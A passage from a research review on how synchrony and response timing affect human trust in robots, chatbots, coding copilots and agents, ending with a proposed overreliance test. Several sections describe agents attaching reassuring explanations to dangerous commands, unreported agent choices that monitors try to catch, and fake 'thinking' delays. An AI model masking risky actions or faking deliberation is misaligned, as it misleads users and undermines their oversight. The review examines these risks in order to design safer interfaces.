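Synchrony affected behaviour more when people meant to keep time with each other (0.64) than when it came about incidentally (0.31), as the shared-intention explanation predicts. Intention made no significant difference to its effect on attitudes. Synchrony was not clearly better than other ways of interacting, such as solving a puzzle together, although only four experiments compared them directly. If a robot already talks with its user or helps with a job, moving in time with the user may add little.

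Rennung and Göritz also found signs that experiments with disappointing results on behaviour had gone unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the average effect on behaviour from 0.45 to 0.31. They found no such signs for attitudes.

### Do people just expect it to work?

Atwood and colleagues argue that participants' expectations could also produce the effect, as with a placebo. Someone who has just walked in step with two strangers may think this is supposed to bring people together, and answer the questionnaire accordingly.

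To test whether people have such expectations, they asked 216 people to read about the campus walk, instead of taking it, and predict how the walkers would feel. The readers expected people who walked in step to feel more connected, more trusting and more like a team, but not happier. They also expected them to feel more similar, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Wiltermuth and Heath found the same pattern, including the absence of an effect on happiness.

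The match shows that expectations could have produced the original result, but not that they did. People would also correctly predict that walking for seven hours is more tiring than walking for seven minutes, but that would not make tiredness a placebo effect. Atwood and colleagues accept that their survey does not rule out a real effect. They also compared the size of the predicted and actual differences and found no significant mismatch on trust, connection, similarity or team feeling. However, the original experiment had only 30 people, so they could easily have missed one.

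In *The Synchrony-Prosociality Link Cannot Be Explained Away as Expectancy Effect*, Tunçgenç, Bamford and colleagues (2023) replied with evidence from infants, who are unlikely to guess what result a psychologist expects. In one experiment, 14-month-olds were more helpful after an adult had bounced them in time with another person, even though different experimenters ran the bouncing and the helping. In others, the synchronous partner was a puppet. Infants of 12 months, but not nine months, preferred partners that had moved in time with them. Tunçgenç and colleagues conclude that children learn the link from experience, since the people who move in time with them tend to be their caregivers.

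They also point to a virtual-reality experiment by Tarr and colleagues in which neither the experimenters nor the participants were told who was in which group. People felt closer to virtual partners who moved in time with them than to partners who made the same movements out of time. Newer measures in the same experiment showed no effect. Atwood and colleagues call these results mixed, while Tunçgenç and colleagues regard closeness as the main measure and think the newer ones may be unreliable.

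The infant studies are good evidence against the claim that the whole effect comes from adults trying to please experimenters. The virtual-reality study is weaker evidence against the placebo argument, because people can see whether a partner is moving in time with them, whatever anyone has told them. Atwood and colleagues doubt that any experiment could hide this from participants.

Synchrony therefore seems likely to have an effect of about 0.3 on attitudes, but whether it affects behaviour is in doubt. Romero-Naranjo, who reviewed the dispute in November 2026, declines to settle it but describes the effect as modest and sensitive to experimental design.

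The two kinds of expectation matter differently for overtrust. An effect produced by a warm experimenter will disappear outside the laboratory, where there is no experimenter, but one produced by participants' own expectations may persist. People who trust a robot more because they think moving together builds trust are as badly calibrated as they would be if synchrony had worked on them directly, because the robot is no more reliable in either case.

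### Falling into step with a robot

People synchronise with robots, sometimes without meaning to. In *Human unintentional and intentional interpersonal coordination in interaction with a humanoid robot* (2022), Mostafaoui, Schmidt and colleagues had 15 people move an arm up and down in front of NAO, a small humanoid robot that was doing the same. Their movements fell into time with the robot's even when they were not trying to synchronise. The coordination was more stable when NAO adjusted its rhythm to theirs than when it kept a fixed rhythm. But the study did not measure trust, and people also fall into time with a dot moving on a screen, so synchronising with a robot does not necessarily mean trusting it.

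Comparisons between a robot that moves in time with a person and one that does not are hard to interpret, because moving out of time with a robot can be tiring. In *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, either the robot or the person led the movements, and the two then did a reaction-time task together. When the robot had led, people responded faster after moving in synchrony with it (435 milliseconds on average) than after moving out of synchrony (451). There was no significant difference when the person had led. Several people in the robot-led group found the out-of-synchrony session taxing because they had to watch the robot while planning different movements of their own, so people may have responded more slowly afterwards simply because they were tired. Fatigue could also affect trust ratings, since people may give a low score to a robot that tires them,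 whatever they think of its abilities.

### Virtual partners

Launay, Dean and Bailes (2013), in *Synchronization can influence trust following virtual interaction*, removed the smiles and glances that usually accompany moving together. Participants heard sounds that seemed to come from another person, but a computer program played the partner's part. People who felt more in time with the partner trusted it more, but their success at the task predicted trust about as well. How closely they actually kept time was related to trust only when they were told to move at the same time as the partner.

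Those instructions made keeping time the task, so participants who synchronized well also succeeded. The result therefore fits the explanations based on reward and shared intention better than the one based on the blurring of self and other, which should happen with or without instructions. Succeeding with a partner also gives a person some reason to trust it, but success at a rhythm task is little reason to trust it with anything else. Participants also thought a person was making the sounds, so the experiment does not show whether they would have trusted a computer.

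Mimicry is similar to synchrony, but the copy comes after a delay. In the best-known experiment, by Bailenson and Yee, virtual characters were more persuasive when they copied people's head movements after four seconds. Later attempts to produce the same benefits have had mixed results.

One research team ran two experiments on this question. In the first, 50 people took turns describing photographs with two virtual characters. One character copied the person's head and torso movements after a delay of one or three seconds, and the other replayed movements from a recording. People felt more rapport with the character that copied them, but they did not trust it significantly more, and the length of the delay made no significant difference. The evidence for the effect on rapport was weak and would not have remained significant after a correction for the number of measures.

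The team then ran a second experiment with 40 people, four characters and a three-second delay, after registering its methods and analysis in advance. The team calculated that this experiment was almost certain to detect an effect as large as the one in the first experiment. Copying had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust. It also had no significant effect on how often people approached each character or followed its advice in a virtual maze.

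These results leave out anyone who noticed the copying. In the first experiment, 11 of 36 people noticed it with the one-second delay, compared with 1 of 26 with the three-second delay. Designers who use mimicry to win people over therefore risk being noticed if the character copies too quickly. The character copied only head and torso movements, so richer mimicry might work better.

### A bending robot and five coins

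*In Sync* (Bartkowski, Nowak and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest sign that a robot's movement can raise trust. The researchers built a robot that looks like abstract art, a flexible one-metre rod on a stand that can bend in any direction. Each of 51 people spent three minutes alone with it, wearing a sensor on their back. For one group, the rod copied the way the person's upper body leaned. It moved at random for the second group and waved from side to side for the third.

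Participants then filled in a 12-item questionnaire about trust in automation and received five coins, worth about $3 in total, as payment. They could put any number of coins into the robot, which might keep them or return up to three times as many.

| | Copied the person | Waved | Moved at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire (1–7) | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Coins staked, of 5 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

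The difference in questionnaire scores was large and statistically significant, but the difference in coins staked was not. People who reported more trust did not stake significantly more coins.

With 17 people in each group, the experiment could reliably have detected only a very large difference in coins, of about one standard deviation. Synchrony may therefore have changed what people did as well as what they said. Bartkowski and colleagues add that the sums were small, that people treated the game as gambling and that the experimenter was in the room, so some may have placed their bets because they trusted the experimenter.

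The questionnaire result may also partly reflect familiarity rather than trust. The biggest difference was on the item "I am familiar with the system", where the typical answer was 5 for the robot that copied people and 1 for the others. Because the questionnaire has 12 items, a four-point difference on one of them raises the overall score by about a third of a point, out of a total difference of 0.7 to 1.0. The copying robot did score higher than the random one on "dependable" and "I can trust the system", but the two did not differ significantly on "reliable" or "I am confident in the system".

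The instructions matter even more. The experimenter told everyone to check how the installation reacted to their movements, but only the copying robot reacted. The other two would have seemed broken to anyone who took the instructions seriously, who would then have good reason to rate them as less dependable.

The robot's movement was also not strictly synchronous. Bartkowski and colleagues made it lag slightly and bend in a slightly different direction from the person, so it both mimicked the person and responded to them. To separate the effects of mimicry and responsiveness, an experiment would need a robot that responds to every lean with a different kind of movement. If people trusted that robot as much, responsiveness would be the cause, and matching the person's movement would not matter.

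Bartkowski and colleagues warn that bad actors could use synchrony to make people trust untrustworthy machines. Their data give reason to investigate this risk but do not show that the tactic would work. The robot had no task to perform, so participants could not have misjudged its performance.

### Judging a team from two turns of the head

Correia and Marques-Quinteiro (2025), in *Synchronous motion predicts enhanced perceived human–robot teamwork*, asked whether synchrony impresses people who are only watching. Thirty-four people watched two short videos online. In both, a person and Elmo, a small tabletop robot, faced each other, turned their heads to look at an object on the table and then looked back at each other. In the synchronous video, both took about two seconds to make each movement. In the other, the robot started with the person but took about four seconds.

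The viewers then imagined that the pair were working together on a task and rated them from 1 to 5. They rated the synchronous pair as more capable as a team, more fluent and more united, although neither video showed any work. Viewers were not significantly more willing to help the synchronous pair (p = 0.06), but this was measured with a single question and few people, so it is weak evidence that synchrony has no effect on wanting to join in.

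The order of the videos made a big difference. The table shows how many points higher viewers rated the synchronous pair.

| | Saw synchrony first | Saw synchrony second |
|---|---|---|
| Capable as a team | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Fluent | 2.42 | 1.17 |
| United | 1.55 | 0.67 |

The figure of 1.07 may be a misprint, because it falls outside the margin of error the paper gives for it, 1.21 to 2.00. If the true figure is in the middle of that range, the order effect on capability is larger than it appears in the table.

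Correia and Marques-Quinteiro suggest that people who have seen a pair in synchrony expect it to continue and are disappointed when it stops. If so, people might undertrust a robot that is usually in time but sometimes slips, and the remedy might be to avoid synchrony that the robot cannot maintain. However, only 15 people saw the synchronous video second.

Because the survey was online, no experimenter could have influenced the answers, but participants' own expectations could have. Everyone saw both videos and answered questions about synchrony as well as teamwork, so they could easily guess what the study was testing. The robot in the asynchronous video was also slower, and viewers may have rated it lower for that reason. A video in which the person and the robot both took four seconds would have separated the effect of slowness from the effect of asynchrony.

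Even if synchrony was the cause, the viewers may not have made a mistake. They had almost no information about the team they were rating, and a robot that takes twice as long as its partner to turn its head might well be a worse teammate. They would be overtrusting only if they kept their high opinion after watching the pair do bad work. The result also differs from what Weiss and colleagues found with an industrial robot arm. Their viewers noticed better coordination but did not rate the robot as more trustworthy.

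### Hardly anyone tested wrong advice

Few of these experiments could have detected overtrust, because few included a partner that was wrong about anything. Bartkowski and colleagues' robot always paid back one coin more than it received, so nobody lost money by trusting it. Correia and Marques-Quinteiro's robot only looked at an object. The virtual maze experiment came closest to testing overtrust, since its characters gave advice that people could take or ignore. But the researchers reported how often people followed the advice overall, not how often they followed wrong advice.

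The nearest evidence on synchrony between people is about conformity, meaning going along with others. Five experiments in Rennung and Göritz's analysis measured it. Synchrony increased conformity in three of them, with effects of 0.59, 0.62 and 0.72. Conformity decreased in the other two, by 0.12 and 0.38, but those decreases could be due to chance. Only the experiment with the 0.12 decrease had an experimenter who did not know which group participants were in.

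The 2019 review *How moving together binds us together* argues that moving together makes people more likely to adopt a group's ideology uncritically. In *New horizons in human bonds*, Tourunen, Tschacher and colleagues (2026) note that other research has linked synchrony to conformity and even to obeying orders to do harm. If synchrony affects groups of people this way, it could conceivably make a person less inclined to question a robot, whether or not they think it is competent.

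A robot that moves in time with someone might therefore lead them to follow its mistakes without raising their trust ratings, and most of these experiments would have missed this effect. Robinette and colleagues staged a fire in which people followed a robot's bad directions, but the robot's timing was the same for everyone, so the experiment could not show whether timing affected how people responded.

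## How to time and test assistants, copilots and agents

Designers have to decide when a product speaks, makes a suggestion or asks for approval, but few researchers have measured how this timing affects the share of wrong answers that people follow. The best recent data comes from software developers and mostly covers what they accept or approve rather than conversation.

### A voice assistant that seems to have taken everything in

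Suppose a patient tells a pharmacy's phone assistant that she has an infection and is allergic to penicillin. If the assistant says "mhmm" just after "penicillin", she has little reason to repeat the word. But the sound doesn't guarantee that the model choosing the medicine will take the allergy into account. Replying too early is a more obvious problem. If the assistant starts to answer after "infection", the patient may never mention the allergy, or may mention it while the assistant is talking and assume that it heard her.

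Fillers such as "let me think" carry a different risk, because they suggest that the system is working something out. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* tested them in virtual reality. Each of the 54 participants talked to nine characters, such as a hotel receptionist, that replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Some waited in silence, some had a spinning icon and a processing sound, and others touched their chin or the back of their head and said something like "Hmm, let's see".

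The spoken fillers made characters seem significantly quicker to respond at delays of 4 and 6.5 seconds, but not at 1.5 seconds. The icons made no significant difference at any delay. Fillers had small overall effects on ratings of engagement and competence, but characters with fillers did not score significantly higher than silent ones at any individual delay. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that a filler can make a wait more bearable without making the speaker seem much more engaging or competent. However, the experiment included no deliberately wrong answers, so it could not show whether fillers lead people to accept them.

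The fillers were also a pretence. The software usually had its answer after about 1.5 seconds and held it back, so a character that stood with its hand on its chin for another five seconds only appeared to be thinking. A product that really needs five seconds to search a database could use the same words honestly, or just say that it is searching.

A more careful acknowledgement would tell the patient only that the system has heard her. "I heard 'allergic to penicillin'" lets her correct a misheard word, whereas "Got it" suggests that the system will take the allergy into account. The answer itself would have to show whether it did, as in "I've left out amoxicillin because of your allergy." Repeating things back takes a few seconds and would be maddening after every sentence, so designers would probably want to keep it for details such as doses, names and dates. No trial seems to have tested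 whether this wording reduces overreliance.

### A copilot that gets in before the plan

Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, tried to time a coding copilot's suggestions so they wouldn't interrupt developers. In their two-month trial, developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions with no added delay, 15.4% with a fixed delay, and 18.6% with a delay that adapted to the developer. "Blind rejections", in which the developer dismissed a suggestion without reading it, fell from 8.3% to 0.36%.

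The adaptive version works in two steps. Once a minute, a language model judges whether the developer is writing new code or debugging, which sets a base delay of 1.1 or 1.3 seconds. The software then adjusts the delay according to the share of suggestions that the developer accepted in the last minute:

delay = base × (1 − K × S)

K is about 0.27 for writing new code. S runs from −1, when the developer accepted no suggestions, to +1, when they accepted all of them. The delay therefore runs from 1.4 seconds down to 0.8, and it can change by at most 0.1 seconds a minute. Someone who keeps accepting half the suggestions ends up with a delay of about 0.82 seconds.

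This rule treats acceptance as a sign that the suggestions are welcome. But a tired programmer who accepts everything without reading it also gets faster suggestions. If fast suggestions do displace judgement, the rule will leave less time to think for the people who need it most. Al Awad and colleagues counted blind rejections but not blind acceptances, and did not report whether the accepted code was correct.

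The delays are chosen to be slightly longer than nearly all the gaps between keystrokes in ordinary typing, so a suggestion appears only after the developer has stopped. This avoids interrupting her mid-word, but she may have stopped to plan. Showing suggestions only when she presses a key to request them would let her choose when to see them, but she would miss some useful ones that she never asks for.

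The trial was also small, with only nine developers who used the tool enough to be counted. The three versions ran one after another, so practice or a change in the work could explain some of the rise in acceptance.

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that developers accept about 30% of the suggestions shown in JetBrains programming tools. A developer who rejects the other 70% can still overrely on the copilot if the accepted suggestions include most of the mistakes that look plausible. The paper also cites earlier research in which developers often accepted a suggestion and put off checking it. A test of overreliance should therefore look for errors in the finished code, because accepting a suggestion may not be the developer's final decision.

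### An agent that asks too often

Software agents edit files and run commands, and many ask their user to approve each step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone is not evidence of overreliance.

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

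About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so most of the problem was there before they had much chance to get tired. They may not have understood the command, or may not have cared much, since they were working in a test environment with nothing to lose. Fatigue, the usual explanation for those figures, does fit the fall from 17% to 5%.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so asking people to approve every step that passed the check would have added very little safety in this test. People might do better if the software asked them about only a few doubtful steps, but the experiment did not test this. Anthropic was arguing for turning its check on by default, and it does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the same test. Without that figure, readers can't tell how well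 the check distinguishes dangerous commands from harmless ones.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where they supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Those who approved actions one by one allowed 40% of the requests in which the agent overreached, compared with 67% for those who had first written rules about when the agent should ask. Those rules determined which requests the second group saw, so the percentages don't fairly compare how carefully the two groups read. With only 18 actions, few people would have developed a habit of approving requests without reading them.

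Developers' accounts fit the idea that people can rely on a system without trusting it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 62.6% said they sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Yet among the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 20.6% approved requests by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

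### Asking for the person's answer first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of measures against overreliance. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Each participant tried two designs. Some designs showed the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others made people answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

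| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Suggestion at once | Answer first, click or wait | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The slower designs reduced overreliance on this choice but hardly changed overall accuracy, so people must have chosen correctly less often when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, they chose correctly in about 72% of those cases when they saw the suggestion at once and 67% with the slower designs. On these rough figures, the slower designs would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time. Yan's trainee teachers, who also judged before seeing advice, lost much less accuracy when the AI was right, so their threshold was about 94%. Either way, asking people to answer first makes most sense where the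 AI is often wrong or its mistakes are serious.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between making people answer before seeing the AI's advice, click to see it, or wait for it. For the whole task, which included choosing a replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but the difference was not significant. People found the slower designs more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user ratings would therefore tend to choose the wrong one. The designs also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't.

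Chen and Gero's later paper, *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), describes an experiment in which 24 people wrote short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with no AI, and with six chatbots that put an obstacle in every exchange. One of the six asked users to draft their own response before it replied. Another required prompts of at least 20 words, a third hid its reply after 15 seconds, and a fourth answered only with questions.

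All six awkward chatbots made people feel that the writing was more their own, but they also increased workload and time. A paragraph took about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about six and a half with the one that required long prompts. On average, writing with any of the six took longer than writing without AI. Asking for a draft first increased frustration the least, but it did not improve people's memory of what they had written.

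Some people found ways around the obstacles. One met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Chen and Gero did not plant errors, so their results are better evidence of friction's drawbacks than of its benefits. The workarounds do suggest that an obstacle needs to make people think about the task, or they will focus on getting past it.

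### Pausing before steps that matter

An agent could ask the user less often and wait for a real answer when it does, which can take less time than constant short pauses. In an invented example, an agent takes 300 steps, five of which are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending an email to customers. Pausing for four seconds at every step takes 20 minutes in total. Pausing for a full minute at only those five steps takes five minutes and gives the user time to read them.

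There is some evidence that people prefer to check an agent's work at chosen points. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people worked with an agent that asked for confirmation either at intermediate steps or only at the end. Intermediate confirmation cut the time to finish by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. This presumably saved time because people caught mistakes before the agent built on them.

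People also seem to engage more with plans than with single commands. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Users often reject a plan just to ask for something different, so the gap doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. But a plan at least shows them what the agent is trying to do.

A pause is of little use if the user can't tell what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request was uninformative. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. A better request would show what the command will do, such as delete 412 files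 outside the project folder.

The wording of an approval request should not come only from the agent. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs around an agent, points out that a model can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command. It recommends putting the software's warning before the model's explanation and allowing one-tap approval only for actions without a warning. This deliberately slows approval by phone.

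The main weakness of pausing only at consequential steps is that the software may misclassify a step. If it treats a deletion as routine, nobody gets the chance to object. Designers can limit the harm from a missed pause by making as many steps as possible reversible.

### Progress displays that report real work

When an agent works for an hour, its user learns about the work mostly from a progress display. A moving list of steps can make the work look thorough, much as Buell and Norton's travel site gained credit for showing its search. To help users calibrate their trust, the display must show something that would look different if the work had gone badly. For example, it could report "Ran 214 tests, 3 failed" with a link to the failures, instead of "Checking the results carefully", which would look the same however the work went.

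Many chatbot answers refer to evidence without showing it. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the chatbot answers they studied appealed in general terms to research, experts or some other outside authority, while only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Some links may have been lost from the records, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. An agent that says it "consulted official guidance" should link to the page it used.

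People can't watch everything an agent does, so a full record is not enough. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated a screen, with the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. A live display can therefore make users feel they are overseeing an agent that is moving too fast for them to follow.

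One answer is to have software pick out the choices a user would want to know about. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring systems can find important choices that an agent did not report to the user, such as an assumption it made when the instructions were incomplete. The monitor must also cite evidence from the agent's record so that the user can check its findings. The drawback is that the monitor may also be wrong, and users may come to trust it too much.

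### When an added delay is deceptive

Software can hold back a finished answer to give the user time to think, or to make the answer seem more thoughtful than it is. Felicia Tan, who led the experiment with delays of 2, 9 and 20 seconds, warned in an interview with WSN that designers who want a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow."

Tan and colleagues nevertheless suggest that writing assistants and research tools might deliberately slow their replies. They acknowledge the risk of misleading users, citing the term "performative deliberation" for pauses and hesitations that imitate mental effort and lead users to credit a system with more reasoning than it did. They also worry that novices would be more easily misled than experts, and that even a short added delay could do harm in medicine or finance.

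To separate the two uses, designers can ask whether the delay would still work if users knew about it. A screen that shows "Your answer is ready. What do you expect it to say?" gives people time to think without hiding anything. A false "thinking" message would presumably lose much of its effect if users knew that the answer had been ready for eight seconds. By this standard, even Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second wait was deceptive, because the screen showed "AI is processing the image" when there was no AI. That is acceptable in an experiment, but a product could use the same wait with an honest message.

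Tan and colleagues recommend that designers either explain deliberate delays or let users control them, which seems right as a default. A hospital might reasonably prefer a false message if it prevented serious mistakes and an honest one annoyed people so much that they switched it off. But this would require evidence that the honest message fails, and nobody seems to have compared the two. The false message could also raise trust in the answers that the delay was supposed to make people question.

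### A test that could settle the question

DuplexAct and similar benchmarks score a model's timing, but not how people respond to it. To find out whether timing causes overreliance, researchers need to vary it separately from the quality of the advice. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to measure overreliance. The researchers planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies while 77 people ranked survival items, summarised an article and planned a trip, then looked for the errors in people's final answers. People who relied on the chatbot more tended to copy whole sections and skip reading the task at the start. Everyone used the same kind of chatbot, so the study could not test the effect of timing.

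A test for a voice assistant might go as follows:

1. Write a right and a wrong answer to each of 50 questions, matched for length and confidence, and record them all in the same voice.
2. For each participant, choose five questions at random to receive the wrong answer, so that an unusually hard question does not distort the result.
3. Play the answers after half a second to one group and after five seconds to another.
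4. Pay people for correct decisions, let them check elsewhere, and record any decision they make before the advice arrives.
5. Compare the groups on overreliance, final accuracy and time taken.
6. Ask everyone how many of the 50 answers they think were right, which measures overtrust as well as overreliance.

A group that gets no AI advice would show how often people make the same mistakes on their own. Researchers should also count wrong decisions that match the AI's separately from other wrong decisions, as Buçinca and colleagues did. With ten options to choose from, few people would pick the AI's wrong answer by chance.

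Two additions would help explain any effect. The first is to give everyone ten seconds with the question before they can ask for advice. If fast advice influences people because it arrives before they have formed a judgement, the difference between the groups should shrink. The second, adapted from *Worth the Wait?*, is to tell half the participants that a timer sets the delay. This should weaken any effect of people assuming that the delay reflects effort, but not the benefit of extra time to think.

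The same design would work for a copilot. Researchers could show faulty suggestions either at once or after a pause, then count the faults left in the finished code. For an agent, they could plant unsafe steps after five requests or after 50. They would also need to count the safe steps that people refuse, because someone who refuses every step would avoid overreliance without getting any work done.

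### How many wrong answers a test needs

Only wrong advice can reveal overreliance, so a test needs many more decisions than it might seem to. Suppose researchers want to detect a rise from 70% to 80%, with an 80% chance of finding it if it exists and the usual 5% limit on false alarms. The number of wrong-advice decisions needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

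The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle term measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the last is the difference squared. If one in ten pieces of advice is wrong, getting 290 wrong pieces in each condition takes about 2,900 in total per condition. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 wrong pieces, or 12,500 in total, per condition.

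These figures assume that every decision is independent, which is true only if each person contributes one. In the test above, each person makes five wrong-advice decisions, and someone who follows one wrong answer is more likely to follow the next. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of wrong answers per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions. With m = 5 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so each condition needs about 520 wrong-advice decisions, or 105 people instead of 58. Baker and colleagues' drone experiment had 17 people. The analysis also has to account for repeated decisions by the same person, as Buçinca and colleagues' did.

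The most important situation to test is one in which a system is right often enough that people have stopped checking it. Making half the advice wrong would cut the number of pieces of advice needed from 2,900 to 580, but the test would no longer resemble that situation, because people would soon notice that the assistant was unreliable and start checking it.
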